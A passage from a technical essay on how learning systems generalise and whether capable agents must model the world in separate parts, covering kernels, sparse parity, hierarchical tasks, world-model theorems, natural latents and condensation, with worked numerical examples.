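Kernel methods are a more flexible way to use similarity. A kernel is a formula for how similar two inputs are. The method predicts by adding up contributions from all the stored examples, each weighted by its similarity to the new input. This can work extremely well if the formula suits the task. For the booking program, let the similarity of two offers be one plus the number of features that both include. If the features don't interact, a kernel method with this formula can use the values of the empty offer and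 the ten single-feature offers to predict the other 1,013 exactly. It stores these eleven offers and a weight for each. The worth of a sea view is the sum of the weights on the stored offers that have one. Only one stored offer has a sea view here, so its weight equals the worth of the view. If the program had learned from offers that combined several features, that worth would be spread over several weights.

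Even then, the formula would use features, because it compares offers one feature at a time. We could remove them by replacing the formula with a list of how similar each pair of offers is. The predictions would stay the same, so generalisation doesn't strictly require features. But the list would have over half a million entries, far more than the table of 1,024 values that the program was meant to avoid.

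The same is true of more realistic tasks. Cagnetta and colleagues note that if the right answer for an image is a sum of contributions from small patches, the amount of data needed by a kernel that compares images patch by patch depends on patch size, not image size. This kernel can't handle a task in which distant patches interact. Retrieval systems, which look up stored text similar to a query, also tend to work well when a trained network has placed texts with similar meanings close together. The network has then done much of the generalising before the lookup begins.

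### When no fixed similarity is enough

Choosing a good formula in advance is harder if nobody knows which features matter. The sparse parity task shows how much harder this can be. Each input has 50 on/off features, and the answer is "yes" if an odd number of three particular features are on. The learner isn't told which three matter.

There are 19,600 ways to choose three features out of 50. Each random example rules out about half of the wrong choices, so after 30 examples the chance that any wrong choice still fits is less than 1 in 50,000. An agent that could test every choice would need no more than those 30 examples.

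Any kernel method whose kernel is fixed in advance needs far more examples. With P stored examples, its predictions can only be mixtures of P patterns, one for each example. The 19,600 possible rules are completely uncorrelated with one another, so P patterns can account for at most P/19,600 of the variation in the answers, averaged over the rules. To account for half of it, the method needs at least 9,800 examples, or more than a million if five features matter instead of three.

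A network that learns features can change which examples it treats as similar during training by increasing the weights on relevant inputs and reducing the others. Cagnetta and colleagues note that when an answer depends on only a few combinations of the inputs, the amount of data such a network needs depends on the number of relevant combinations, not the total number of inputs. A network with one hidden layer is enough for this.

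Parity is difficult even for these networks, because knowing only one or two of the relevant features doesn't help predict the answer. Gradient descent therefore has very little to guide it at first, and networks sometimes memorise the examples long before they find the rule, a delay known as grokking. According to Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a complicated combination is much quicker to learn if it shares inputs with simpler combinations that also affect the answer. For example, if the answer also depends on the first feature alone and on the first two together, the network can learn each of these in turn and then the combination of all three.

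### Functions built from small steps

Most answers that interest us depend on far more than three inputs. The neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio and several collaborators argue that deep networks, which have many layers, can handle this many inputs because these answers can be worked out in a modest number of steps, each using only a few values. A function is compositionally sparse if we can build it from steps that each use at most a fixed number of values, and the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of inputs.

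Poggio (2025), in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, gives the example of multiplying eight numbers in pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs, and so on, which takes seven multiplications. Suppose we round every number, including the intermediate results, to one of ten values. A table for the whole calculation needs 10^8 entries. A table for one multiplication needs 100, so seven separate tables need 700, and a single table shared by all seven multiplications needs only 100.

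Danhofer and colleagues report the corresponding result for networks. To come within ε of the right answer on d inputs, a network with one hidden layer can need around ε^(−d) adjustable weights, while a deep network that follows the steps needs around d × ε^(−2). With eight inputs and an error of 0.1, that is around 100 million weights for the first network and 800 for the second. This result is about network size, though, and a small network may still need a lot of data to find the right weights.

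If the learner can see the intermediate results, it can learn each step separately. Danhofer and colleagues suggest that this is why language models solve harder problems when they write out their reasoning. If the learner sees only the inputs and the final answers, it may be unable to learn a function even though the function is built from small steps. Poggio proves, as do Danhofer and colleagues, that every function a computer can calculate efficiently is compositionally sparse, because a computer works in small steps. These functions include ones that cryptographers design to look random. Danhofer and colleagues acknowledge that if modern cryptography is secure, no efficient learner can work out such functions from examples.

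Compositional sparsity alone therefore can't explain why networks learn some tasks from so little data. The steps also don't have to correspond to properties that anyone would recognise, since the adding machine with the scrambled running total worked in small steps too.

### The random hierarchy model

Cagnetta and colleagues measured how much data it takes to learn hidden steps. They used the random hierarchy model, a family of artificial tasks in which the learner has to name the class that a string of symbols came from. A generator starts with the class and replaces it with a short group of symbols, picked at random from m alternatives. It then replaces each of these symbols with a group of lower-level symbols, again picked from m alternatives, and so on for L levels. The learner sees only the final string and its class. Pictures have a loosely similar structure, since a face has eyes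 and a mouth, and an artist can draw each in several ways.

No group can come from two different symbols, so the groups that come from the same symbol are synonyms, and swapping one for another never changes the class. If a learner discovers that "gh" and "hi" are synonyms, it can replace both with a single new symbol. Doing this for every pair halves the length of the string, and repeating it at every level leaves only the class.

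Synonyms occur equally often with each class, so a learner can find them by comparing how groups of symbols correlate with the class. These correlations are faint at the bottom of the hierarchy, because each level of random choice dilutes them. Each level multiplies the number of examples needed by m, so with n classes the total is about

n × m^L

Deep networks in the experiments learned the task with about this many training examples. This number and the length of the string both grow exponentially with the number of levels, so the data needed grow only as a fixed power of the length. On two-level tasks, networks with one hidden layer succeeded only after training on a sizeable fraction of all possible inputs.

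The most direct comparison between learned features and fixed similarity comes from Cagnetta and colleagues, who trained deep networks whose layers matched the structure of the task. When trained in the "lazy" regime, in which the weights hardly move and the network behaves like a fixed kernel, the networks again needed exponentially more data as the inputs got longer. Even with a suitable architecture, they had to learn features to avoid this growth.

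*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) has since proved that a deep network can learn these tasks from roughly m^L examples. The proof applies to networks whose layers match the hierarchy and are trained one at a time. It is still a conjecture that networks with few layers need exponentially more examples.

An agent can do even better by predicting its own features. In *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026) compare this with predicting missing symbols, which is roughly how language models train. Their method groups pairs of symbols that tend to have the same neighbours, gives each group a new symbol, then repeats the process on the new symbols. Because it always predicts nearby symbols at the same level, the correlations don't weaken at higher levels. They prove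 that, under certain assumptions about the grammar, the amount of data needed stays almost constant regardless of the number of levels. Networks trained by gradient descent showed the same pattern.

The table applies these results to tasks with eight classes, eight symbols at each level, and four alternative pairs for each symbol. It leaves out constant factors, so it shows only how the requirements grow.

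| Levels | Length of string | Possible strings | Learning from class labels | Predicting missing symbols | Predicting own features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 131,072 | 512 | 2,048 | 512 |
| 4 | 16 | 8.6 billion | 2,048 | 8,192 | 512 |
| 6 | 64 | 7 × 10^38 | 32,768 | 131,072 | 512 |

The last two methods find the hidden symbols but not the names of the classes, which still require some labelled examples.

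Real language is less tidy than these tasks because its words can be ambiguous and its sentences take many shapes. But in these tasks the answer depends on every input and can change abruptly when one symbol changes, so the experiments show that hierarchy alone can make a task learnable. Cagnetta and colleagues exchanged synonyms in the input and measured how much the network's internal state changed. The exchanges stopped affecting the state at about the amount of training data the network needed to begin classifying new strings correctly.

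So these networks generalise by using features, in the sense that they register which symbol a group stands for and ignore how it is written. This doesn't show that each feature has its own part of the network. Ren and colleagues point out that a learner generally can't recover the exact rules of the hierarchy, and doesn't need to. Each layer only has to find substitutes that the next layer can use.

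### Separate inputs are not enough

If the problem is finding the right features, it might seem that an agent would generalise well once it had them. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, found that this isn't so. They trained networks on a curve shaped like a round hill, whose height at any point is

exp(−2(x₁² + x₂²))

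The two coordinates arrived as separate inputs, so the network had no features to discover. It was trained on positive and negative values of each coordinate, but only on points where both coordinates had the same sign.

An ordinary network, in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, learned its training points but did badly on the new combinations. A network that processed the two coordinates in separate modules before combining them usually got both right. A third network, identical to the modular one except that its first layer mixed the coordinates, also failed. The results were similar for other curves and sets of training points. Qian and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which networks received independent factors as inputs and usually didn't learn to combine them.

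The modular network could generalise because each module learned to square its own coordinate. Once the modules could square 0.5 and −0.5, the network could handle the two values together even if they had never appeared together in training. Fitting the training points didn't require the ordinary network to treat the coordinates separately, because many ways of mixing them fit just as well.

Knowing the structure of a task in advance can also greatly reduce the data needed to learn it. Qian and colleagues consider a task with D independent parts, each of which takes m examples to learn alone. A learner that knows which input affects which output needs only about m examples, because each example gives information about all D parts. A learner that has to discover this needs around D × m^D. For four parts and m = 10, that is 40,000 examples instead of 10. To discover that an output does not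 depend on a certain input, the learner has to compare examples that are close together in every dimension, which brings back the curse of dimensionality. In their experiments, a training penalty that favours modules did produce modular networks, but the data required still grew exponentially with the number of parts.

In two or three runs out of 20, even the modular network learned a wrong rule that fit all the training points. In the simplest version of this rule, each module squares its coordinate but keeps the sign, and the later layers ignore the sign of the total. At (0.5, 0.5), this rule and the correct one both give a height of 0.37. At (0.5, −0.5), the two signed squares cancel, so the network predicts 1 when the true height is still 0.37. Like "green" and "grue", the two rules give the same answer for every case the network has seen, so only a further bias could have led it to prefer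 one.

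## Do theorems show that a capable agent must model the world in parts?

Several theorems show that any agent that performs well enough, whatever its design, must contain information about how its world works, but none shows that the agent must hold this information in separate parts.

### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these results comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. A regulator is anything that acts on a system to keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed that designing a regulator requires making a model of the system, which engineers had regarded as optional. According to their theorem, if a regulator works as well as possible and is no more complicated than necessary, its structure must match that of the system it controls.

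The proof shows much less than this. Conant and Ashby call a regulator successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Suppose a regulator sometimes takes different actions when the system is in the same state. If the actions lead to different outcomes, the regulator could make the outcome more predictable by sticking to one of them. If they lead to the same outcome, the variation is needless complexity. So the simplest successful regulator always takes the same action in the same state, and the "model" in the theorem is the list of states and the action it takes in each. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that the list could contain the same action for every state, which would hardly be a model of anything. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) add in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the proof doesn't cover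 every good regulator, because it leaves out those that are more complex than they need to be.

Virgo and colleagues prove a replacement that does. In their theorem, a model is a set of beliefs that an observer can attribute to the regulator without contradiction. Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when its heater is on and cools at the same rate when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on below 20 degrees and off at 20 or above. If the heater starts on at 18 or 19 degrees, or off at 20 or 21, the room will stay between 18 and 21 degrees. An observer can therefore treat the thermostat as believing that the room is at 18 or 19 degrees when the heater is on, and at 20 or 21 when it is off. These beliefs also update correctly. After a minute of heating, a room that was at 18 or 19 degrees is at 19 or 20, and the thermostat's next reading distinguishes between the two.

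A second observer could attribute different beliefs to the same thermostat. The room soon alternates between 19 and 20 degrees, so this observer could say that whenever the heater is on, the thermostat believes the room is at exactly 19 degrees. Virgo and colleagues accept that the model belongs partly to the observer, and that it may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, yet it keeps a door open, so under their theorem we can credit it with a permanent belief that the door is in a position from which it will stay open. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. Both count as good regulators, so we can't learn much about what an agent has inside from its ability to keep one thing steady.

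### How an agent's choices reveal a world model

Richens and colleagues require the agent to achieve many different goals. They assume a world with a finite number of states, in which the agent can always see the current state and has at least two actions. Each action leads from one state to the next with fixed probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. They define a world model as a set of estimates of these transition probabilities.

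A goal is a series of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such series. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest series. The theorem applies to any agent with limited regret, meaning that for every goal up to some depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of a perfect agent. Richens and colleagues call δ the failure rate.

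The proof relies on goals that force the agent to commit itself at the first step. Suppose that pressing a lever opens a hatch with probability 0.3. The agent must press the lever ten times, and it can succeed in either of two ways:

- step left at the start, and have the hatch open at most k times
- step right at the start, and have it open more than k times

The agent can't influence the hatch, so its best option is the likelier alternative. If k is 2, the chance of at most two openings is 38%, so a perfect agent steps right. If k is 3, the chance of at most three openings is 65%, so it steps left. Anyone who gives the agent these goals in turn and watches its first step will see it switch at k = 3, and can estimate the probability as 3/10. The estimate is rough, because the agent would switch at k = 3 for any probability from about 0.26 to 0.35. More attempts make the estimate more precise.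 Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome produces a complete world model.

In general, if the true probability is P, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose a hatch opens half the time and a perfect agent is given goals of depth 51, which allow 25 attempts. Then P = 0.5, δ = 0 and n = 51, so the error is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1. The actual error would be only 0.02, because a perfect agent would switch at 12 or 13 openings out of 25, which gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52.

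| Depth of goals | Perfect agent (δ = 0) | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 501 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 5,001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The table gives the largest possible error for P = 0.5. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as a perfect one must have an accurate model if it can match that rate on goals that are long enough.

The guarantee is weaker for rare outcomes. If P = 0.001 and n = 51, a perfect agent's error could be as large as 0.006, six times the probability itself. In a world with many factors, every outcome may be rare. If ten on/off factors each change at random, there are 1,024 possible next states, each with a probability of about 0.001, so estimating zero for all of them would satisfy the bound. The theorem would guarantee that the agent knows something about such a world only if the agent could handle much deeper goals.

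Agents with only immediate goals need no model. A gambler who has to win on the next play needs to know only which of two machines pays out more often, so the choice is the same whether they pay out 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that watching a perfect agent of this kind can't narrow down any transition probability, since its choices would also be perfect in a world where every action had the same effect.

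They tested their method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions, using agents that had learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. The average error of the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for the least experienced agents with goals of depth 10, and 0.031 for the most experienced agents with goals of depth 200 or more. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them, but the method still worked because their average regret was low. However, these agents planned their actions using an explicit model built from their experience. The experiment confirms that an agent's model can be recovered from its behaviour, but it doesn't test whether an agent designed without a model would acquire one.

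### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random. An agent that tossed a coin at the first step would reveal nothing about the hatch, yet it would still succeed at least half as often as a perfect agent. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below one half. Such an agent has to favour the likelier alternative whenever the difference is large enough, so an observer can look for the point where its preference changes. The estimate is less precise, and for the hatch that opens half the time, the bound on the error rises from 0.10 to about 0.18.

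Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. "At most 12 openings in 25 attempts" covers more than 16 million sequences of successes and failures, but a goal with only two sequences can be just as informative. Suppose the hatch again opens with probability 0.3, and a perfect agent can aim either for an opening at the first attempt or for three failures in a row. It should choose the failures, because their probability is 0.7³, or about 0.34. If four failures are required, their probability falls to 0.24 and the agent should choose the opening. From these two choices alone, we can infer that the hatch opens with a probability between 0.28 and 0.32.

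The theorem also holds for agents that can't see the whole state, even if every state looks the same to them. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually make all its attempts at the lever. It needs knowledge only for its first step, and it may never find out whether it has succeeded. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to what the agent observes, a perfect agent in such a world wouldn't have to know anything about the hidden states. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false. So what an agent must know depends heavily on the goals we expect it to achieve.

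### Would a lookup table contain a world model?

Richens and colleagues conclude that no agent can become general without learning a world model, contrary to the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that intelligent behaviour needs none. Their conclusion is correct if "learning a world model" means acquiring a policy from which someone could work out such a model, but a lookup table can be a policy of that kind.

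With ten attempts at the lever, there are eleven versions of the goal, one for each k from 0 to 10. A table could store the correct first step for each version, which is "right" for 0, 1 and 2, and "left" for the rest. An agent that used this table would achieve these goals as often as possible, and anyone could infer from the entries that the hatch opens about three times in ten. But the table doesn't contain the number 0.3, and the agent never calculates with it. Similarly, one could find the value of a sea view in the booking program's lookup table only by subtracting one entry from another.

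The same is true for the full set of goals. The theorem is about policies, so two agents with the same policy yield the same world model, even if they work differently inside. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. The theorem therefore establishes that a capable agent holds certain information, but not that the agent holds it compactly or in separate parts.

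A table for every goal would be too big to build. According to Cifuentes, the number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially, so it soon exceeds even the number of conversations in Block's table. A real agent that met the standard would have to be more compact. It could store the transition probabilities and plan with them, as the agents in the experiment did. For 20 states and five actions, this takes 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities. But this model is a lookup table of what the world does, and it has no features either, because its states are just labels.

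Features would help if the world had more states. With ten on/off factors, a list of transition probabilities between whole states has more than a million entries for each action. If each factor changes independently of the others, 20 numbers are enough, because the agent needs only two for each factor, the chance that it will be on next if it is on now and the chance if it is off now. The theorem applies equally to an agent with the million numbers and to one with the 20. Concluding that a capable agent will have the 20 requires a further assumption about the agent's memory or the amount of data it learns from.

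### Causal models

A theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), is more relevant to whether agents must model the world in parts. It concerns agents that must cope with changes in how the world works, rather than with new goals. If an agent knows which change has occurred and performs nearly as well as possible under a large enough set of such changes, its policy determines an approximate causal model, which specifies which things in the world affect which others.

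A barometer shows why such changes matter. Its reading falls before a storm because both depend on air pressure, and an agent can use the reading to predict storms without knowing this. But if someone tampers with the barometer, the agent has to know that the reading doesn't cause the storm, or it will keep relying on the barometer.

Having to achieve new goals doesn't alone require this kind of knowledge. Richens and colleagues consider a world whose state consists of two variables, X and Y, where X affects Y at the same moment. Nearly any set of transition probabilities between whole states is consistent with either X affecting Y or Y affecting X. An agent can plan perfectly with those probabilities, so it can achieve every goal without knowing which variable affects the other.

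A causal model describes the world in parts, but in this theorem the parts come from the assumptions. Richens and Everitt begin with a world already divided into variables, and each change acts on particular ones. They then derive how the variables affect one another. An agent could also meet the theorem's requirement using a table with a separate set of responses for every change. The causal model would follow from the pattern of entries, just as the hatch's probability did.

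### What an agent has to remember

An agent that can't see everything may have to remember what it saw earlier. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves theorems about this kind of memory. The theorems require the agent to have low regret only on average across tasks, so it may do badly on a few.

The tasks are bets on what the agent will observe if it takes certain actions. Suppose a delivery robot passes a window that is either lit or dark, then reaches a closed shop door. The chance that somebody will answer a knock is 80% if the window was lit and 20% if it was dark. A robot that remembers the window can win its bet 80% of the time in both cases. A robot whose memory is the same in both cases has to make the same bet. If it always bets on an answer, it wins 80% of the time after a lit window but only 20% after a dark one, where its regret is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. Its average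 regret over the two cases is 0.375.

It can't do better by betting at random. Nayebi proves that if the right bet differs between two histories, and each probability is at least γ away from one half, then an agent that merges them in memory has an average regret over the two of at least c/2, where

c = 4γ / (1 + 2γ)

In the example, γ is 0.3, so c is 0.75 and the minimum is 0.375. An agent with low average regret can therefore merge only a few such pairs.

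These bets are not always enough to recover a world model. An agent should bet on an event the same way whether its chance is 60% or 90%, and Nayebi gives examples in which even a perfect set of bets leaves the probabilities undetermined. One can recover them by also letting the agent choose between a bet on the event and a lottery with known odds. With ten lotteries spaced evenly between 0 and 1, a perfect agent's choices give the probability with a typical error of no more than 0.05.

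Nayebi applies the same argument to lasting conditions that an agent can't see directly. If two conditions call for opposite bets in situations that look alike, the agent's memory has to keep track of which one holds. Nayebi compares this kind of memory to emotions, which influence behaviour across many tasks.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result and tests it in a small maze. A corridor leads to a fork, where the agent has to go up or down to reach its goal. In some episodes the up and down controls are swapped, and the agent can find this out only by trying one of them. An agent without memory reached the goal 19% of the time, less than the 50% it could have achieved by picking a direction and sticking to it. Three agents with memory succeeded 75% to 88% of the time. Once they had tried one branch and returned to the fork, a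 simple classifier could predict from their internal states whether the controls were swapped, with at least 97% accuracy. For the agent without memory, the classifier did no better than chance.

The most successful of the three had no memory except a record of its last few steps. A lookup table with an entry for each such record would distinguish the two conditions just as well. The maze also has only one hidden fact, so the experiment can't show whether agents that need several facts store them separately.

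### Does memory have to be modular?

One of Nayebi's results, Corollary 3, seems to answer this question. It concerns tasks that fall into separate blocks, and Nayebi describes its conclusion as "informational modularity". Suppose half of the delivery robot's tasks involve knocking on doors and depend on whether the window was lit. The other half involve choosing a route and depend on whether a street was blocked. For each block i, the corollary states that

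qᵢ ≤ 2r / (pᵢ × c)

Here r is the agent's average regret over all tasks, pᵢ is the share of tasks that belong to the block, and c is the same as before. The left side, qᵢ, is how often the agent's memory merges two histories that it must keep apart for a task from the block. If the average regret is 0.01, pᵢ is 0.5 and c is 0.75, then qᵢ is at most about 0.05.

A block that makes up half of the tasks accounts for half of the average, so the agent can't have high regret in that block and low regret overall. For a block that makes up only 5% of the tasks, the limit on qᵢ rises to 0.53, which is hardly a restriction.

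The robot has two facts to remember, each with two possibilities, so its memory could be a single number from 1 to 4, one for each combination. This memory has no separate parts, but it never merges histories that must be kept apart for either block, so qᵢ is zero for both blocks. A table with an entry for every complete history also satisfies the corollary, because it never merges anything. The blocks don't have to involve different information either. If both kinds of task depended on the window, the robot could remember that one fact and use it for both.

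Corollary 3 therefore shows that an agent's memory must serve every common kind of task, but not that it must have a module for each. Nayebi defines memory as any function of the agent's history, which doesn't specify how the memory is organised. Yet in discussing the results, Nayebi lists modular decomposition as one consequence of what tasks demand, and expects capable AI systems to develop specialised modules. They may well do so, but the corollary gives no reason to expect it.

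An undivided memory, like the scrambled adding machine, doesn't have to take up more space than a divided one, but it can be harder to use. Ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 possible combinations. If the robot numbers these in an arbitrary order, then to tell whether the window was lit, it needs a list of all the combinations in which it was. A robot that stores each fact separately can check a single bit.

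Nayebi also proves that any two agents must have equivalent memories, each translatable into the other, if both agents have an average regret close to zero on the same tasks and both memories are minimal. A minimal memory keeps histories apart only where some task requires it. This excludes the table of complete histories, which keeps track of many differences that don't matter.

Nayebi's result doesn't exclude memories that are divided into different parts, or not divided at all. One robot could use one bit to store whether the window was lit and another to store whether the street was blocked. A second could store the window in one bit and use the other to record whether the two answers are the same. A third could number the four combinations. All three memories are minimal, and each translates exactly into the others, but only the first robot's has a separate part for each fact. In the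 second robot's memory, a different answer about the window changes both bits. The result gives no reason to prefer the first robot's memory, so those who expect capable agents to converge on the same natural abstractions, or ways of dividing up the world, need a further argument.

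## Is there one right way to divide the world?

Nayebi's theorem does not determine how the delivery robot should divide its memory. If the window and the street were separate parts of the world, the robot would have a reason to store them as separate facts. This reasoning applies to agents in general only if the world has such parts and agents with different goals find the same ones.

### Systems that nearly come apart

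Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions within each part are much stronger and faster than interactions between parts. His example is a building perfectly insulated from the outside, with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room.

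Suppose two rooms have two cubicles each. Every hour, each cubicle's temperature moves a quarter of the way towards that of the other cubicle in its room, and a hundredth of the way towards that of the cubicle across the wall.

| Hours | Room A, left | Room A, right | Room B, left | Room B, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 24.7 | 24.4 | 15.6 | 15.3 |
| 10 | 24.1 | 24.1 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
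| 100 | 20.7 | 20.7 | 19.3 | 19.3 |

Temperature differences within each room halve every hour, while the difference between the rooms shrinks by only 2% an hour. For the first few hours, you can predict one room fairly well while ignoring the other. After ten hours, one thermometer per room is enough, because each room affects the other only through its average temperature.

The rooms are the right units because cubicles interact more strongly within a room than across the wall. If the wall conducted heat as well as the partitions do, grouping the two left-hand cubicles together would work just as well as grouping by room.

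Very few of the systems one could write down are nearly decomposable, but Simon thought nature was full of them. For example, atoms within a molecule usually hold together much more strongly than separate molecules do. Simon was unsure whether we can understand the world because it is nearly decomposable, or whether we notice only the parts of it that are.

### What reaches a distant observer

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, argues that a small summary of a system captures everything about it that affects distant things. A faraway star's gravitational pull on us depends on its mass and position, not on how the plasma swirls inside it. In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he gives the example of a water bottle. It contains an enormous number of molecules, but six numbers are enough to describe its position and orientation.

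Summaries work because most information is lost to noise as it travels. Suppose people pass a yes-or-no message along a line, and each person gets it wrong 1% of the time. After ten people the message is right 91% of the time, but after 500 it is barely better than a coin toss. According to Wentworth's telephone theorem, in a world where things directly affect only their neighbours, only information that passes almost perfectly from step to step matters at very long distances.

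Wentworth contrasts our universe with one that works like a cryptographic hash function. Such a function turns a file into a short string, and changing one character of the file changes the string unpredictably. In a universe like that, predicting anything would require knowing nearly everything, so an agent would gain nothing by describing the world with features.

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that many kinds of minds will settle on roughly the same summaries, and that these are mostly the ones people use. The telephone theorem supports only part of this, since it is about how information spreads, not what agents do with it. The summary can also depend on where the observer is. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Wentworth, imagined a house that broadcasts *The Simpsons* in one direction and the residents' heart rates in another. Wentworth agreed that the two directions would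 give different abstractions.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, describe when two agents' concepts must match. A latent is a quantity that an agent's model uses to explain its observations, such as the temperature of a gas. Let X₁ and X₂ be two observations, such as the detailed states of two distant regions of the gas. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

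- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)
- Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Mediation means the observations are conditionally independent given Λ, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common. Redundancy means you can work out Λ from either observation alone. The temperature of a gas roughly satisfies both conditions, because you can measure it in any sizeable region and, once you know it, observing one region gives you almost no more information about another.

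Suppose a second agent makes the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but uses a different latent to explain what they share. Since Λ can be inferred from either observation alone, it is part of what they share, so the second agent's latent must determine it. If both agents' latents are natural, each determines the other. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only a natural latent is guaranteed to be determined by whatever latent the second agent uses. This is because the second agent could have used X₁ or X₂ itself as its latent.

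The theorem also has an approximate version, which matters because exact natural latents are rare. For instance, two thermometers with random errors both depend on the true temperature, but neither reveals it exactly. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, somebody flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The second batch nearly always shows which side came up more often in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side that was.

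Natural latents give some reason to prefer the delivery robot that stores its two facts separately. If X₁ and X₂ are two glimpses of the window, their natural latent is whether the window was lit. If they are two glimpses of the street, it is whether the street was blocked. But if each glimpse shows both the window and the street, the natural latent is the combination of the two facts, and any way of numbering the four combinations can represent it. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents already agree on how to split up their observations, and in this example that split determines the features.

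### Filing information by question

The mathematician Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation begins with the questions an agent may need to answer. In *Condensation* (2025), Abram Demski explains it using an information desk where a clerk uses notebooks to answer visitors' questions. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps answer. Visitors can ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to keep the pile small for every possible set of questions.

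*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin flip decides whether the topic is animals or tools. Three words are then chosen at random, each "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. The result contains four bits of information, one for the topic and one for each word. The table shows how much the clerk has to read under three filing systems.

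| Filing system | Bits read for one word | For two words | For all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook for each word | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| One notebook for everything | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A shared notebook for the topic, and one for each choice | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The last system needs the least possible reading in every case, yet it takes up four bits, the same as the single notebook. Separate parts reduce the reading needed to look things up, an advantage that the arguments about storage don't cover.

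Eisenstat proves that if two systems achieve the minimum, then for any group of questions, the notebooks tagged with every question in that group collectively contain the same information in both systems. Gillen and Chiang (2026) write in *A summary of condensation* that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of this result. They also explain that the minimum is achievable only if each answer reveals everything in the notebooks used to produce it, as any of Kirchner's words reveals the topic.

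The match can be looser when the world has no obvious places to divide it. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat considers a walker who steps left or right at random. One agent might divide the walk at step 50 and then divide each half again, while another first divides it at steps 40 and 60. Both divisions explain the walk equally well, but no single position in one corresponds to a position in the other. The second agent could still estimate the walker's position at step 50 from the positions at steps 40 and 60, with a typical error of about two steps.

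Demski points out that the theory leaves out how much computation is needed and depends on the clerk fetching every tagged notebook. It also takes the questions as given. Two agents who want to know different things may need different notebooks, even in the same world.

### When the task chooses the parts

*From monoliths to modules* (Boyd, Nowak and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to split a model of a changing process into simpler modules. A group of quantities can form a module if, once you know the group's current hidden state and inputs, knowing the past doesn't help you predict its future.

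Boyd and colleagues illustrate this with a Mars rover. Its camera images depend on the motor commands only through its position, so navigation can be a module. The battery and the internal temperature form a single module because the battery's efficiency depends on temperature and the heater runs on the battery. The weather doesn't depend on the rover's commands, so it is a third module. The procedure removes the smallest module it can find at each step, and if several are equally small, the choice between them can change the final division. Boyd and colleagues give no experiments on trained models.

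The modules the rover needs depend on its mission. By day it has to reach a destination, so it needs to track only its position. At night it stays parked and has to avoid freezing, so it needs to track the weather, the battery and the temperature. If each of these four quantities had ten possible values, the full model would have 10,000 states, the daytime model ten and the night model 1,000.

Ignoring differences between states in this way is an example of state abstraction. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a numerical reward, a strict form called bisimulation lets the agent merge two states if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of merged states. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) compares this with coarser schemes, some of which separate states only if they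 call for different actions. Coarser schemes save more memory but discard more information that another task might need.

Suppose a robot sorts parcels that are red or blue and heavy or light. If its reward depends only on weight, it can ignore colour. If its reward depends only on colour, it can ignore weight. If red, heavy parcels and blue, light ones belong in one bin and the rest in another, the bins divide the parcels in a third way, by neither colour nor weight alone. A robot with all three tasks has to distinguish all four kinds of parcel, but any two of the three distinctions are enough to do that. Adding tasks increases what the robot has to know, but doesn't necessarily determine how it should divide that knowledge.

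### Does perception show the world's real parts?

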